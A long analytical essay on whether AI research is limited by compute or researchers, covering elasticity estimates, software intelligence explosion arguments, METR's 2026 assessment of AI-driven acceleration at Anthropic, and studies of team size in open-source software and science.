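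ln(K / L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two inputs appear to be close substitutes. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, compute per researcher should rise about 380-fold at this estimate, compared with about fivefold if σ were 0.7.

Whitfill and Wu then changed the definition of the compute input. Because small experiments can mislead about large models, they replaced K with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to frontier size:

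E = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is how many times smaller than a frontier run an experiment can be and still be good enough to learn from. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier size are enough, x is 1,000. With this definition, σ was estimated at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rose.

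The same facts can support both answers. In an invented example, wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth of its earlier level, and a laboratory uses 100 times as much research compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by the square of the relative price change, so σ is 2. But the compute used in the frontier training run has also grown 1,000-fold, so a near-frontier experiment costs 100 times as much, and each researcher gets a tenth as many. Experiments per researcher have fallen by only the square root of their price increase, which gives a σ of 0.5.

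Neither specification is clearly right. The first has better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that specification were correct. For the second, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, the input whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but it has probably changed since 2014.

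The labor data are weak too. The headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers. Reliable pay figures exist for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu relied on sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The results held up when they used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, with σ at 2.30 in the first specification and about zero in the second. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate from the first specification fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although a σ below 1 implies that compute would eventually limit research.

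The method also assumes that a laboratory can choose its cheapest mix of people and chips every year. In practice, hiring takes months and companies commit to data centers years ahead. A laboratory's ratio of chips to researchers may therefore reflect the recent arrival of a large order rather than how well one input can replace the other. Prices may also respond to the laboratories' own choices. A company with plenty of compute can bid up wages because each researcher is more valuable to it, and this would look like substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using general local wages for skilled workers, and got similar estimates of 2.77 and 0.13.

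Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give different teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute. This would avoid most of these problems but would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Does compute put a ceiling on research?

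The elasticity matters most in the debate about AI systems that do research themselves. If such systems matched human researchers, a laboratory could gain the equivalent of thousands of times its present staff without buying more chips for experiments. Some researchers expect this to cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. Others expect a shortage of compute for experiments to stop it early.

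Their argument relies on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI, for example, cited a study of US manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital (σ) at 0.7. If AI research is similar, its ceiling is about five times the present speed. Tom Davidson disputes the comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economic estimates imply ceilings from 2 to about 100 times the present speed, but considers anything below 10 implausible. He argues that unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and optimize every part of the software, while a washing machine factory has fewer such options. His preferred range for σ is 0.83 to 1, which implies a ceiling of at least 32 times the present speed.

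That argument depends on a judgment about what unlimited researchers could do, which is close to the question in dispute. His objection to extrapolation is harder to answer. In the economic studies, the ratio of labor to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by several powers of ten. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and economists use it largely because it is mathematically convenient. The same objection applies to the last two columns of the table above, including the rows that favor Davidson's side. Estimating the effect of doubling a laboratory's staff requires much less extrapolation.

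Studies that cover longer periods also tend to find higher elasticities, possibly because companies need time to reorganize production around an input that has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganize a laboratory in days, but human staff would take longer, so hiring many people at once could raise output only a little at first and more later.

Past spending is evidence against the simplest version of the ceiling argument. Greenblatt and Lifland write in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that compute for AI research grew more than 10 million-fold in the 12 years or so after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that set off the modern boom. Suppose the workforce grew 1,000-fold, so compute per researcher rose 10,000-fold. If companies had started by spending equally on compute and researchers, and σ were 0.7, compute's share of the budget should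 have fallen to about 2%. Instead, compute makes up more than half of spending at several laboratories. Raw compute and researchers therefore can't be strong complements, unless something else kept raising the need for compute.

Laboratories may have had to spend more on compute because frontier models grew. On this view, the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which became more expensive to run as models got larger. Forethought answers that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell over ten years, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This counts against an elasticity close to zero, because the loss of experiments would then have held back progress however many researchers joined. It counts less against an elasticity of 0.7, because a growing workforce could then have made up for a moderate loss.

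The world total may also be the wrong measure. A laboratory that spends half as much on experiments as on its final run can afford 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of that run, whether the run costs $1 million or $100 million. Individual laboratories may therefore have been able to run as many useful experiments as before, even while the world total fell.

Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This helps less with methods whose benefits appear only in large models, such as multi-query attention.

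Davidson concludes that there is a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Even the top of his preferred range for σ is uncertain. At the bottom of the range, 0.83, a thousandfold increase in research labor gives about 10 times the effort, compared with 32 times at σ = 1.

### A company with fewer, slower researchers

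Greenblatt and Lifland try to avoid the formula by asking readers to imagine three companies, each with total compute equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| Company | Staff | Quality of staff | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | Nobody above the median at a frontier laboratory | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | Like a future frontier laboratory | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | All as good as the best human researchers | 50 years |

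SlowCorp has so little time to think between experiments that it would surely waste much of its compute. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match its progress in a tenth of a year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar or larger, so they expect at least another tenfold speed-up, and their best guess is about 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be severely hampered but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why the returns to labor stop at exactly the level of today's laboratories.

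The CES function offers an explanation, because when σ is below 1 and the inputs are in balance, cutting labor by a given factor changes research effort more than raising it by the same factor. With equal weights and σ = 0.7, dividing labor by 50 divides effort by 15, while multiplying labor by 50 raises effort only 3.4-fold. With σ = 1, either change alters effort by a factor of 7. The thought experiment therefore works only if σ is near 1 or if current laboratories have too little labor for their compute.

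Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this objection by comparing research to farming. A farm that loses nearly all its water grows much less wheat, but a farm with plenty of water gains little from more. They doubt that today's laboratories happen to be right between these two cases, given how much the supply of compute has changed. However, this wouldn't need to be a coincidence, because companies keep adjusting their spending and so should stay near a balance between staff and compute even as both grow. The objection is weaker for speed and talent, because companies have never been able to choose how much of either to buy. No laboratory can pay its employees to think 50 times faster, and the supply of exceptional researchers is limited.

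A week may also be unfairly short for human projects, which take days just to start, so Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks. Imagining a present-day laboratory cut to SlowCorp's size overnight also exaggerates what such a company would lose. A company that had always had few people and plenty of chips would have developed different methods, perhaps using computers to search automatically through thousands of designs.

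The thought experiment's allowance for overlapping work is its most useful part for judging ordinary hiring. Greenblatt and Lifland chose the staff numbers so that growing from 800 to 4,000 people helps about as much as growing from 4,000 to 200,000. The first step multiplies useful labor by 5^0.7 = 3.1, and the second by 50^0.3 = 3.2. With the second exponent, a large laboratory that hired ten times the staff would get only twice the useful labor. The exponents are assumptions, deliberately pessimistic about large teams, but even people who expect enormous gains from automated researchers don't expect the same from hiring more people, because new employees add parallel work, while most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from its extra time and talent.

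### How strong the feedback is now

AI systems already help with AI research, so money that improves a model may also speed up work on the next one. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress if compute and human staff stop growing. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- **The return to research** is r, the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so r is 1.
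- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5 ECI points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, or about 7 points for each tripling.
- **The response of research effort to capability** is how much more research a laboratory gets done for each additional ECI point. This is the least certain of the three.

With r = 1, each tripling of efficiency must triple research effort. Tripling efficiency adds only 7 points, so each point must raise effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

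The actual productivity gain was at most about 9% per ECI point. The ECI score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. On this estimate, tripling efficiency less than doubles research effort, and the acceleration fades.

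Even below the threshold, feedback can more than double the long-run effect of extra research effort. At 9% a point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. An extra 1% of research effort first raises efficiency by 1%, the better models then add 0.56%, and those improvements add another 0.31%. If this continues indefinitely, the total gain is about 2.3%. The multiplier would be smaller with a more realistic figure for productivity.

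The conclusion that feedback is too weak depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress across all stages of training was tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, r is 2.1 and each ECI point needs to add only about 7%, less than the 9% estimate. But effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

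Whitfill and Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, describe the calculation in a note for METR (2026) as a very loose first draft. They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The threshold estimate is also an average over 16 ECI points. Recent models probably add more to research than earlier ones did, so the current response could be well above that average.

Even strong feedback can produce just a temporary growth spurt if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose the compute a model requires is split equally between two parts, and AI systems can improve only one. Reducing that part almost to zero would halve the total, and further work on it would then save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because some tasks have natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

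Tadepalli comes closer to predicting an explosion. In his model, an explosion requires AI systems to be able to do a growing share of research tasks and to do more work per unit of compute. The returns must exceed 1 for both requirements, and his central estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

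Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments. If near-frontier experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, the 49% figure is too high.

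## Evidence from inside laboratories: interviews and the effect of AI assistance

Cunningham and colleagues suggested asking people inside laboratories how much difference extra staff or compute would make. In March 2024, interviewers had already asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies an extreme version of that question. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports their answers.

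### What five researchers expected

The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company. The copies had the same skills as the person they replaced but thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much research labor. In the scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent pace, and the copies ran on separate chips.

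The researchers then estimated how long a past project would have taken at this company, and how quickly the company would make several years' worth of ordinary progress. The table shows their estimates as speed-ups.

| Researcher | One past project | 3 to 5 years' worth of progress | 10 or more years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | No estimate |
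| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | No estimate | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times | 5 to 10 times |

Forethought summarizes the range as 2 to 20 times. If we take each person's answer for the shortest period, the median is 3.3 times, which is small for 900 times the labor. If every doubling of labor helped equally, doubling the staff would speed up progress by about 13%, and ten times the staff would speed it up by about 50%. The first doubling probably helps more than that, because extra labor should help less and less as experiments run short of chips.

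Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more thinking wouldn't bring an enormous speed-up. Another could list many things to improve, from the optimizer to data selection, but each change would still need testing.

The interviewed researchers disagreed about how much labor could save on compute. Researcher 5 thought that eliminating every bug would make the experimental part of a project only 5% faster, while researchers 3 and 4 expected it to make that part 2 to 5 times as fast. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a bug. Coding errors are rare in large runs because people test the code on small runs first. Experiments that work perfectly but answer a misguided question waste compute much more often, and more thought might prevent them.

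Estimates of how much the whole project would gain from better allocation of staff and chips varied even more, from 5% to 100-fold. One researcher argued that companies already use their GPUs very efficiently, especially in large runs. Another thought that poor communication and work of doubtful value held companies back, but suspected that most progress came from a few exceptional experiments that would happen anyway.

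How much extra staff would help also depends on the type of research. Small experiments often take longer to code than to run, so a company with more programmers could do many more of them. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular use, needs little compute, and one researcher thought it was limited more by talent than by compute. Extra staff would help less with techniques that work only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of training on human ratings of answers, which improves GPT-3 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

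These are guesses by five people whom the interviewers found through their professional networks. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews took place before the first reasoning models, which changed what laboratories spend their research time on. Even this group expected a company with 900 times the labor to make far less than 900 times the progress.

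### METR's investigation of Anthropic

AI assistance has since made part of the thought experiment real. A laboratory whose researchers all use capable coding agents has something like extra staff, without having to spend time hiring them. The comparison is imperfect because the agents are much better at some tasks than others and people still have to direct them.

The most thorough attempt to measure the effect of AI assistance is METR's investigation of Anthropic, whose results appeared on November 5, 2026. METR conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. It also used internal data, including headcount, code output, staff surveys, and records of who had contributed to which advances, according to METR's list as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

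METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chan and Huamani quote the finding in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* as the company having made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. METR's staff also considered evidence beyond the index and thought the overall pace had probably doubled on well-specified tasks, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true factor was 1.3 or 3.

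This was more than many specialists had expected. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's reasons for surprise: research has diminishing returns and progress depends partly on compute growth, so a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

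Anthropic's own estimates had also been lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company judged that AI help made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR reviewed the public and private versions of that assessment and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic later published a figure of 1.7 times with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 times is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

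thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. METR had data on three later models, whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their scores make a lasting acceleration more likely, but outsiders can't test the models.

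METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae reports that METR considered this figure very uncertain. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. The 80% applies to October 2026. METR thought that other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

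### Training compute still grew

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Training compute could still have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much to Anthropic's progress each year as before, while something else contributed more.

In an invented example, a laboratory's training compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, so its effective compute grows 12-fold. If a capability index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, making it rise 1.9 times as fast requires effective compute to grow 12^1.9 = 112-fold a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to grow 28-fold a year instead of threefold.

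Training compute's share of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, then falls from 56% to 29%. That is still large enough that the laboratory would fall well behind its new pace if its training compute stopped growing. A 28-fold annual gain in efficiency would be extraordinary, which is some reason to take seriously METR's own warning that the index may exaggerate the acceleration.

The finding covers training compute, so it doesn't show how much additional research compute helped. Anthropic's total compute spending and headcount also grew rapidly over the year, so more experiments and more people may explain some of the faster progress that METR didn't attribute to AI.

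METR saw no evidence that a shortage of training compute, experiment compute, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because new information had changed its understanding of the possible limits several times.

This doesn't contradict the researchers who in 2024 expected experiment compute to be the main limit. They were imagining 900 times the labor with compute growing as usual, and Anthropic's increase in labor has been far smaller. A shortage of chips for experiments might also already be slowing Anthropic's progress, even if nothing prevents it from continuing at its present pace.

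### Why a twelvefold gain for staff can mean a doubling for the company

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect than METR found in the models. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

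METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. It had also criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its sample size, its question wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers on this subject (METR, 2026).

It is also unclear what such a multiple means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets an earlier claim strictly. Under its interpretation, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI help if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour without burning out. However, someone answering a quick poll may be thinking only of the tasks they gave to Claude, or counting work they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand.

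People can even be wrong about whether AI helps at all. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR had 16 developers do 246 programming tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. The developers had worked on the projects involved for an average of five years. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's abstract.

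The tools have improved a great deal since then. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying in February 2026 that AI now probably speeds developers up more, although selection effects made METR's new data very weak evidence of how much. The trial is therefore a poor guide to the current gain, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. An error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's 12 to 8, still far above 2, so it would explain only part of the gap.

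Some of the rest comes from work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes four-fifths of someone's work 12 times as fast and leaves the remainder unchanged, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.8/12 ≈ 0.27 of the old time, so that person is 3.75 times as productive overall.

Limited compute further reduces the effect for the company as a whole. Even if research labor had risen 12-fold, the production function discussed earlier would predict only 1.8 to 2.3 times the research effort, given a weight of two-thirds on compute and an elasticity of substitution between 0.7 and 1. The formula is uncertain, but it shows that a large gain in individual productivity may only double the laboratory's research effort.

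The October poll was about the newest model, but the most recent benchmark scores came from models that had finished training by then. Researchers did most of the work behind those scores with weaker assistants. If the newest assistant is as useful as staff believe, some of its effect will appear only in later models.

Outside the laboratory, people report smaller gains. METR's *Featured Research* summarizes an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubted that the gain was even that large. Asking about value is better than asking about speed, because doing many more tasks adds little value if the extra tasks aren't important.

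### More code, fewer finished products

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic conceded that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, according to the summary site Mentat. The median estimate of the gain in its poll of 130 researchers was about fourfold.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the figure still implies a substantial gain. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of code is as good and concise as it was before 2025, then applies several standard economic models. All of them imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He presents this as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

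A simple version of such a model shows why the conclusion is plausible. Suppose coding was half of a researcher's job, and research output is proportional to the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the research. If coding was a third of the job, the exponent is a third and research output doubles. Each additional unit of code adds less research than the one before, but an eightfold increase still adds a lot.

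The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth what it used to be. Researchers from MIT and the Wharton School studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* gives their results for agents that write and edit code alongside a developer:

| Measure of output | Increase | Multiple of the earlier level |
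|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% | 8.4 times |
| Pull requests (proposed changes to a program) | 65% | 1.65 times |
| Software releases | 20% | 1.2 times |

Lines of code rose by about the same factor as at Anthropic, but pull requests rose far less, so each proposed change contained about five times as many lines. If the same has happened at Anthropic, its eightfold rise in lines of code represents a much smaller gain than Kwa calculated.

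The researchers attributed the small rise in releases to "human bottlenecks" in the later stages of development. Before a company can release software, people have to test it, review it and check its security. In a survey by the software company GitLab, 85% of 1,528 respondents agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it.

AI research may lose less at this stage. A researcher can run rough code once, look at the result and throw the code away, while a commercial product has to keep working for its customers. But a new training method is of no use until someone has tested it, which takes compute, and most software companies don't have this bottleneck. The number of releases is also a crude measure, since a developer may put more improvements into each one.

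Code output and model scores can also rise together without one causing the other. A better model writes more code and gets higher benchmark scores, whether it improved because of earlier coding help or a larger training run. Anthropic's eightfold figure therefore doesn't measure how much the extra code contributed to the next model.

### What this implies about adding staff

Anthropic's estimates can be used to roughly calculate the return on labor. If AI made the company's progress 1.6 times as fast by effectively multiplying its research labor by 4, each doubling of labor raised the pace by about 27%. If the 12-fold figure from the polls is right, each doubling raised it by only 14%. The second result is close to the 13% from the interviews, but this may well be a coincidence, since both calculations rest on guesses.

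Hiring people could work better or worse than these figures suggest. New employees can contribute original ideas and judgment, which Anthropic's AI systems mostly don't do yet. METR heard that AI helps mainly as an assistant and makes few fully autonomous contributions. But new employees need time to learn the work, and one interviewed researcher warned that adding engineers can slow a project down because they end up reviewing each other's code.

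The calculation also depends on an index that may not represent useful work well. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and multi-step tasks than Epoch AI's does. As with other scores based on easily graded tasks, the index may show more acceleration than there has been in messier work, in which case the 1.9 figure overstates the effect of AI assistance. METR also gave reasons to think that Anthropic progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later improvement look larger.

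The error could also be in the other direction. According to METR, the index has at times understated growth in models' practical effects, and some of the growth rates METR examined had risen further in recent months.

Outside readers can't weigh these possibilities properly because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from METR's full report of about 100 pages. That analysis is the part most relevant to whether staff or chips now limit Anthropic's research. Even with access to the evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A similar investigation of another laboratory would at least show whether Anthropic is typical.

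Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

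## Studies of team size in science and software

Few outsiders can see how a frontier laboratory's research changes when its staff doubles. Open-source software and scientific papers are easier to study because they leave public records of who worked on what.

### Why output per person might fall

Frederick Brooks argued in his classic *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now known as Brooks's law. He gave two reasons: somebody has to train the newcomers, and people working on connected parts of a program have to talk to each other. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so 20 people have 190 pairs and 200 people have 19,900.

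The time spent training new staff matters most when the deadline is close. Suppose ten programmers have a month of work left and their manager adds five more. For the first month the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. The team does 7.5 person-months of work instead of 10 and finishes about five days late. With two months of work left, the same five people would have let the team finish about five days early. A laboratory that hires for next year's model can therefore make up most of the lost time.

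Communication can take up more of each person's time as a team grows. If every pair needs to talk for ten minutes a week, each member of a 20-person team spends about 3 hours of a 40-hour week talking, and each member of a 200-person team spends 33. The larger team has only 1.9 times as much total time left for other work, which is less than a team of 120 would have. Managers avoid this by splitting people into groups. Ten groups of 20, with one link between each pair of groups, need 1,945 links between people, compared with 19,900 if all 200 people talk to each other.

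Splitting people into separate teams works only if their work can be divided. Rating a model's answers, writing separate test problems and running one experiment with many settings divide cleanly because nobody has to know what the others are doing. Rewriting the software that every training run uses can't be divided as cleanly.

Output per person can also fall because people put in less effort when their own contribution is hard to see. Psychologists call the overall decline in output per person as groups grow the Ringelmann effect, after the French agricultural engineer who described it in 1913.

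### Two open-source studies with opposite results

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found the reverse of Brooks's prediction. They studied 164 open-source projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors, and counted commits (saved sets of changes to the code) in five-day windows. On average, output R grew faster than c, the number of developers active in the same window:

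R ∝ c^(4/3)

Twice as many active developers produced 2.5 times as many commits. This effect appeared mostly in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers.

Sornette and colleagues offered two explanations, one of which is that a change by one developer prompts others to repair it or build on it. This may be a real benefit of teamwork, but it also means that a mistake and its repair both count as output.

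The other explanation, which doesn't depend on teamwork, is that a few people do far more than the rest. Suppose one programmer in 100 does as much as 50 ordinary ones. A team of 10 usually has no such person and produces 10 units of work. A team of 100 has one on average, and with one it produces 149 units, about 15 times as much with ten times the people. But unequal contributions explain only part of the result. For the Apache web server, the distribution of contributions implies an exponent of about 1.1, while the measured exponent was 1.5.

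Two years later, Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer found that output per person fell as teams grew. They studied 58 popular projects, all with more than 50 contributors, and measured how many characters developers changed each week. They counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, give the study's exponents for output per person as −0.24 to −0.86, depending on the measure. At −0.86, doubling the team cuts each member's output by 45%, so the team produces only 10% more.

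Maillart and Sornette replied that the two studies had looked at different projects, since most of those in the 2014 study had fewer than 50 contributors. Gut and Goldman tested this in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) by applying each study's method to both sets of projects. The table shows in how many projects output grew faster than the team.

| Method | Projects from the 2014 study | Projects from the 2016 study |
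|---|---|---|
| 2014 method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| 2014 method, corrected | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| 2016 method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| 2016 method, corrected | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The choice of method mattered more than the choice of projects. The 2014 method dropped periods in which the link between team size and output wasn't statistically significant, which removed many of the weakest relationships. The 2016 method included each project's first days, when a few developers often upload code they wrote earlier, which looks like a burst of work by a tiny team. Gut and Goldman kept all periods to correct the first problem and left out each project's first 330 days to correct the second.

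Even then, output grew faster than team size in 85% of all the projects by one method and in 37% by the other. Different definitions of a team may explain much of the remaining gap. In a busy week before a release, more people take part and each does more, so output rises faster than the number of active developers even if hiring another person would add nothing. Counting everyone who contributed in the past 295 days has the opposite problem, because it includes people who fixed one small thing and left.

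### A larger sample

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues, 2022) compared eight measures of output in 201 projects with 2 to 1,711 members. The sample included similar numbers of projects from most size ranges, so that neither small nor large ones would dominate. Doubling a team reduced output per person by 22% to 30%, so total output rose by 40% to 56%. If every doubling had the same effect, ten times the people would produce 3.1 to 4.4 times as much. This is close to the square-root rule used earlier to illustrate the parallelization penalty.

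These figures compare teams with similar patterns of collaboration, but collaboration changes as a team grows. Developers in larger teams tend to edit the code of more colleagues, which was associated with higher output, although output was lower when a larger share of their edits was to other people's code. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation, and output per person in small teams varied by a factor of about 10,000. Gote and colleagues found some evidence that output per person peaks at 7 or 19 members, but only on two of the eight measures, and this evidence disappeared once they accounted for collaboration.

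Data from companies are less clear. Gut and Goldman describe a study of industrial software projects in which over half the data were discarded for poor quality. The remaining data mostly showed no statistically significant economies or diseconomies of scale. I think output per person is likely to fall in large teams that share code, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

### Do small teams have the more original ideas?

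The amount of code a team writes is a poor measure of whether its ideas are new. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans studied originality in more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version that *Nature* published in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million.

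They used the disruption index, which depends on what later authors cite:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. D is close to 1 if later papers cite the paper but not the work it built on, and −1 if they always cite both. A paper with F = 60, B = 20 and R = 20 scores 0.4.

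As teams grew from one to 50 members, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Part of the difference is because small and large teams choose different subjects. When Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject matter, nearly two-thirds of the effect remained.

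The pattern held in 90% of disciplines, but computing and engineering were consistent exceptions. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data on papers covered only journals. The result is therefore weakest in computing, the field closest to AI research.

The index is also in dispute. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that larger teams list more references, which lowers D. Suppose the paper above had cited more of the earlier work it used. Ten of the 60 papers might then count toward B instead of F, and R might rise from 20 to 120. D would then fall from 0.4 to 0.1, although the discovery is the same.

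Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size. Their proposed new index, which calculates D separately for each reference and averages the results, rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It ranks a prize-winning or otherwise celebrated paper above an ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 26% to 79% for the original index.

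Lin, Li and Wu (2025) had already argued in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the original finding survives controls for reference length, citations and date. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) then criticized the new index in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, using the example of a Nobel-winning paper that reported making a new state of matter in sodium soon after another team had done so in rubidium. The original index gives the paper −0.55, as expected for work that extends an earlier discovery, while the new one gives it +0.61. The new index weights every reference equally, and a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper cannot produce a negative score, so a long list of obscure references makes a paper look disruptive.

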